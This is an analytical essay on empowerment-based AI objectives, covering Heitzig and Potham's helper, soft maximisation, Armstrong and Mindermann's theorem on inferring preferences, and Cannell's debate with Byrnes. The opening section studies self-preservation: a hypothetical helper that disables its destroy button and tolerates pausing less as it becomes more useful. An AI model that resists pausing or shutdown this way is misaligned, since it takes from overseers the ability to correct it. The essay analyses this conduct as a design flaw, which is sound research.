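People can correct a flawed helper only if they can stop it. Heitzig and Potham analysed whether their helper would let them. A person has *y* bits of power with the helper's assistance and *x* without it. A working pause button adds 1 bit, because the person can then decide whether the helper runs, and a working destroy button adds another bit. The helper expects the person to pause it with probability *p* at each step and to destroy it with probability *q*, and it can enable or disable both buttons.

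They conclude that the helper will usually allow the pause button and disable the destroy button, because the person loses the helper's assistance temporarily in a pause but permanently if the helper is destroyed. With *y* = 100, *x* = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, they report that the helper allows pausing if *p* is below about 1/11. This threshold makes rough sense because the button adds 1 bit at every step and removes 10 bits in a fraction *p* of the steps.

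However, the proof contains an error that makes the helper look more tolerant than it is. The objective gives a moment at which the person has *I* bits a burden of 2<sup>−ξη*I*</sup>, where η sets the aversion to inequality between moments as ξ does between people. The proof uses *I*<sup>−ξη</sup> instead. With ξη = 1, the proof's version gives the published 1/11. The objective as defined gives, apart from a small correction for discounting,

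$$p < \frac{1}{2^{d}-1}, \qquad d = y - x.$$

| Bits of power the helper adds (*d*) | It allows pausing if *p* is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (always) |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/31 |
| 10 | 1/1,023 |

The difference between the two buttons remains after the correction. If *d* = 10 and the person never pauses the helper, it allows the destroy button only when *q* is below about one in 400,000. But the helper's tolerance for pausing falls quickly as it becomes more useful. Its own estimate of its usefulness also matters. If its description of outcomes counts worthless switches, it will overestimate *d* and resist being paused most when people have the most reason to pause it.

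The agent in *Conservative Agency* accepted shutdown because it was penalized for gaining abilities, but Heitzig and Potham's helper resists shutdown because it counts its own survival as part of people's power. In a different context, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the helper assume a small chance that it will break down or start acting against people's power. That should give it a reason to keep people less dependent on it, and perhaps to leave them a way to destroy it.

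### Maximising less hard

Heitzig and Potham also propose that the helper should not always take the action with the highest score. Much like the noisily rational person, it chooses action *a* with a probability proportional to

$$2^{\beta Q(a)},$$

where *Q*(*a*) is the action's score in bits and β sets how hard the helper maximises. They call for this *soft maximisation* because the helper's model may be wrong, and because their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power.

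The protection from soft maximisation depends on the size of the measure's mistake. Suppose β is 1 and the helper has a thousand ordinary actions that score 5 bits, plus one harmful action that the measure wrongly scores at 8 bits. The helper takes the harmful action 0.8 per cent of the time. If the measure wrongly scores it at 15 bits, the helper takes it 51 per cent of the time. Repetition also weakens the protection. Even at 0.8 per cent, there is a 55 per cent chance that the helper will take the harmful action at least once in 100 decisions, so if the harm is irreversible, soft maximisation mostly just delays it.

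The drawback is that the helper skips good actions as often as bad ones. If the 8-bit action were a much-needed repair to a lift, the helper would still take it only 0.8 per cent of the time, because nothing in the score distinguishes an improvement from an error.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which the state that the proxy ranks highest is the one people rank lowest. An agent that chooses by this kind of soft rule moves erratically at low optimisation settings, but as optimisation increases, it almost always ends up in that worst state. The paper also proves that such proxies can exist even when the agent cares about every attribute that people care about, so a complete description of outcomes would not remove the need for caution. To choose β, designers need some idea of how large the measure's errors can be, and a β that is safe for one helper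 may be unsafe for a more capable one that can find larger errors.

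## Are the remaining choices easier to get right than a person's values?

Designers who find these choices too hard could go back to inferring what people want from their behaviour. However, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants, even if the helper can already predict everything the person will do.

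### One behaviour, opposite wants

One way to model a person is with a reward function *R*, which represents what they want, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skills, habits and biases. Any pair for which *p*(*R*) equals the person's actual policy explains their behaviour perfectly.

Suppose somebody goes to the study every evening. At least three pairs fit:

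- They want to do exactly what they do, and they always do what they want.
- They want nothing in particular, and they go to the study out of habit.
- They hate going to the study, and they always do what they want least.

Every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward. Some other ambiguities in reward inference disappear if the helper watches a perfectly rational person in enough different settings. This ambiguity remains because the helper already knows the person's policy, and watching for longer only shows more of it.

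The uncertainty can lead to large losses. Suppose the helper must open one of two doors, and one is worth 1 to the person and the other −1. If it can't rule out either door being the better one, opening a particular door risks a loss of 2 compared with the right choice, and tossing a coin gives an average loss of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem with the same pattern: whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

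When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. Every such pair generates the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to that program, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

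A realistic explanation of a person's behaviour also has to record their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Suppose that recording such biases takes 30 extra bits. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so the realistic explanation starts about a billion times less likely than its simplest rival. Both predict the same behaviour, so no observation can change that ratio. Simplicity also can't separate a person's real wants from their exact opposites, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely lengthens the program.

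The argument has gaps. Someone could design a programming language in which the realistic pair has a very short code, and the claim that realistic pairs are complex is a conjecture. Still, a helper needs assumptions about how rational people are, or about which rewards are likely, that it can't get from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, which suggests that people share such assumptions.

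### Which kinds of empowerment avoid the problem?

Neither capacity nor effective empowerment requires the helper to split a person's policy into wants and mistakes, so both give the evening visitor the same score whether they love the study or hate it. The two measures avoid the theorem only by ignoring this difference, which matters a great deal to the visitor.

Individual power avoids only half of the problem. Heitzig and Potham's helper doesn't use the person's reward, but it does use a planner, a model of how people act under each goal, and behaviour alone determines neither the reward nor the planner.

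Suppose the person at the drinks machine presses the coffee button every morning. If the helper assumes that people press the button for the drink they want, it concludes that this person can get either drink. Counting "no drink yet" as a third goal, they have log<sub>2</sub> 3 = 1.58 bits of power. If it assumes that people always press the wrong button, it concludes that they can get neither drink on purpose and have 0 bits. Under the second assumption, the helper would swap the wires to raise the score, and the person who wanted coffee would get tea. It would make this mistake without any belief about which drink they wanted.

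Sensible designers wouldn't assume that people always press the wrong button, because they already share a normative assumption about buttons. Subtler cases are harder. For example, a person who only ever visits the study may not want to visit the other rooms, or may not know how to find them.

Experimenters can learn a planner by giving people goals. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building Minecraft houses in 18 sessions, with a transparent blueprint showing each player what to build. They compared eight models of human behaviour. After ten minutes, people working alone had built 80 per cent of a house. A model trained to maximise reward had built 99 per cent, and one that only imitated the recordings had built 41 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning had built 75 per cent, and it predicted people's actions far better than the reward-maximising model did.

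This method still assumes that the players were trying to build the houses in the blueprints, but few people would dispute that. It is harder to apply to the goals that matter most, since nobody can assign a volunteer the goal of leaving a marriage or a religion. The method also helps both approaches, since they use the same planner, one to infer goals and the other to calculate individual power. Individual power is therefore easier to get right mainly because calculating it doesn't also require inferring the person's goal from their behaviour.

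### Cannell's argument from common means

Perhaps a helper could do without most of this knowledge, because people with different aims need many of the same things. Jacob Cannell makes this case for very capable AI in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Someone who hopes to found a library and someone who hopes to sail round the world would both benefit from health, money, knowledge and influence. Cannell concludes that a safe AI need not learn a detailed model of human values if it empowers people instead.

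In a reply to a commenter, he expresses the idea as a limit. Let *w<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at time *t*, *V* its value to the person and *P* the power they have in it. If *f* picks the plan with the highest discounted total, his claim is that

$$f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(w_t)\Big) \;\approx\; f\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t V(w_t)\Big) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

So the more patient people are, the more closely the best plan for gaining power should match the best plan for getting what they value. He expects this to hold for people with a wide range of values, though not for someone who wants to die.

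His best supporting argument is that values change, so errors in a model of them compond. A model with a 95 per cent chance of staying accurate each year has only a 21 per cent chance of still being accurate after 30 years. Savings and good health will probably still be useful whatever the person has come to want. This is a good reason to preserve options for the distant future, especially if the helper can later learn what the person wants.

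However, two plans can match at almost every step and still have very different results. Suppose a person has £1,000 that doubles every decade, and six chances to spend it, one now and one at the end of each of the next five decades. They care only about how much they spend, so their best plan is to save the first five times and then spend £32,000. A helper that maximises their power would support the first five decisions and oppose the sixth, which is the only one that gives them anything they value.

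### Spending power, and wanting to spend it

Charlie Steiner made this objection in the comments under Cannell's post, and added that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would prefer him to value power for its own sake. Steven Byrnes developed the same point in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He argued that an AI that maximised people's power to get what they ultimately want, such as friendship and beauty, would not want them to "cash in" that power for those things.

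Cannell concedes that empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want, which is why his title includes "almost". He would use a learned model of human values for short-term enjoyment, such as an expensive meal, and he thinks this part is much easier to model. That is plausible, because a helper can soon find out whether someone enjoyed a meal. But the design then includes value learning, and someone must decide where the long term begins.

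A commenter warned that a short cutoff would make the helper short-sighted, a long one would make it hoard, and a fixed one would cause problems at the boundary. Suppose the cutoff is a year, and somebody wants to pay a deposit on a voyage that leaves in eighteen months. The helper opposes the payment because it would reduce their savings. Six months later, the voyage falls within the cutoff, so the helper counts the enjoyment and recommends paying, but the ship may be full by then.

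In a reply included in Byrnes's post, Cannell also suggests having the AI maximise people's power at a set date. If that date were 2048, its objective wouldn't depend on how people used that power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this would remove his specific objection. But the AI would still have a reason to oppose a retirement cruise in 2047, and no reason to protect anybody's options after 2048. Cannell's more general version spreads the target over time, using a learned discount rate and a learned model of short-term wants, both of which would have to come from value learning.

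The two also disagree about whether the AI would change people's values. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively than a brainwashed person. This explains why it wouldn't need to make people work harder, but not why it wouldn't remove their desire to spend. He adds that the AI would have to preserve people's identities. Designers would then need to say which changes a person can undergo and remain the same person.

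Byrnes gives an example of how hard that could be. Automatic contracts might one day coordinate people better than trust and friendship do, so people without those feelings might have more power. He would still want the feelings to survive. To guarantee this, designers would have to list friendship among the things the AI must not remove, so they would need to know that people value it. Byrnes suspects that with enough such additions, the empowerment part would become unnecessary, because an AI that cared about human flourishing would empower people anyway. He may be right, but somebody would then have to specify flourishing, which is the problem Cannell hoped to avoid.

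### Three tests from the comments

Another commenter imagined an AI that forces somebody to sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every action matters enormously, but the person can't foresee the effect of any of them. With eight keys and three presses, there are 512 possible outcomes and capacity is 9 bits. If the person can only guess, their capability for each outcome is 1/512. With ζ = 2 and the current state on the list of goals, their individual power is

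$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 512 \times \tfrac{1}{512^2}\right) \approx 0.003 \text{ bits}.$$

The objection therefore rules out capacity as a measure but not individual power, because individual power includes a model of what the person can work out. Cannell himself says a practical measure should count only actions people could feasibly find.

One commenter cited the lunar-landing copilot that hovered when its designers gave too much weight to keeping options open. Cannell answers that the game is too short, and that the copilot would land if fuel were limited and the pilot had years to live after landing. He is probably right about the spacecraft, but a helper that looked years ahead would also have more reason to discourage spending.

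The hardest test came from a commenter called JenniferRM, who asked how the AI would treat someone who decided, after centuries of life, that they had lived long enough. Cannell accepts that it would want them to go on living, and argues that an AI with ideal knowledge of human values would too. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour. Before the tumour, the man would have wanted to be protected from this, and he would probably accept a cure now. The argument is persuasive in his case, but less so for a dying patient who cannot be cured. Another commenter noted that several countries permit euthanasia. Cannell's defence also depends on what people would want on reflection, so he needs a view about values to show that empowerment gives the right answer.

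### Comparing the inputs

The two approaches share several inputs, so the useful comparison is between the inputs themselves:

| What designers must know | Who needs it | Can one setting serve many people? | Can they find an error in advance? | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What this person wants now | Reward inference | No | Sometimes, by asking | Help towards the wrong goal |
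| How people act on their goals | Reward inference, individual power | Partly, since skills differ | Yes, for goals they can assign | A wrong goal, or a wrong estimate of ability |
| Which actions the person can take | Capacity, and most planning | Partly, since bodies and knowledge differ | Yes, by testing | A trapped person whom the helper considers free |
| Which outcomes or goals count | Both approaches | Often, but badly for unusual needs | Partly, if people can inspect the list | Working switches and locked rooms |
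| How far ahead to look | Both approaches | Poorly, since patience and plans differ | Partly, by trying sample decisions | Hoarding, or neglect of the future |
| How to weigh reliability and fairness | Individual power, and any helper with several users | Yes, as a public policy | Yes, if they publish the numbers | The wrong people or options get priority |

Designers can test most of the inputs below the top row before anybody uses the helper, and can reuse much of that work for other people. In that sense, these inputs are easier to get right than one person's current wants, which can change within minutes. The main exception is the horizon, which depends on plans and patience that vary almost as much as wants do.

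An error in a shared input can also affect more people. If a helper with a million users guesses the wrong goal for 5 per cent of them, 50,000 people get the wrong help, but they can tell it so. If its description of outcomes omits something that everybody needs, all million users may suffer. A strictly goal-agnostic helper wouldn't learn of the omission from complaints about what users want, so its designers would need another way to hear from users.

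Wrong guesses about goals can also set a helper back. *MindZero* (2026) tests a helper that watches a person assemble two coloured blocks and must work out which two they want. If it decides too late, it can do little to help, but if it decides too early and picks the wrong pair, it may have to undo its work, and the penalty can be large, according to the paper.

### Has value learning become easier?

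The comparison has shifted since Cannell wrote, because goal inference now works in much larger settings. In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, players rated the goal-inferring helper 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 1.7 for a helper trained to imitate an expert assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They particularly liked how the goal-inferring helper responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others. These ratings suggest that goal inference is useful but well short of human skill, at least in this game.

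In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied repeated interactions between a person and an assistant, where only the person sees some important fact about the world. They give efficient learning algorithms for both parties that approach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible joint performance. Halving the average shortfall from that level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires the person to follow a suitable algorithm, so applying it still requires knowing how real people behave.

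Language models may supply some of that knowledge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes users' intentions in ordinary language and prompts a language model to act as a user with a given intention. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the language model is the planner. It has learned from text in which people explain one another's aims and mistakes, so it probably reflects many of the normative assumptions they share. Designers still have to assume that those explanations are roughly right, so this doesn't refute the theorem. People also disagree about such explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

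A helper that can talk can ask people what they want. Suppose the right train ticket is worth 10 to somebody, the wrong one is worth nothing, and having to answer a question takes away 1 from that value. A helper that is 60 per cent sure which ticket they want should ask, because asking yields 9 on average and guessing yields 6. It should stop asking once it is more than 90 per cent sure. This only works if the helper can tell how sure it is, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* warns that agents built on language models don't reliably keep track of their uncertainty. The paper's own method represents the possible goals in ordinary language, so people can also spot a wrong guess before the helper acts on it.

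The same advances help goal-agnostic methods, since a language model could also simulate how people would pursue each goal in a family. But these advances weaken the argument that designers should avoid inferring goals because it is too hard. That argument remains stronger for wants people haven't formed yet, because people can't describe them or reveal them through their behaviour.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists human agency as one of five values, not as the whole objective. Empowerment could still have a narrower use in a system with several values. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses it to teach an assistant when to "step out of the way" and leave an important decision to the person, after the person has told the assistant a good deal about what they want.
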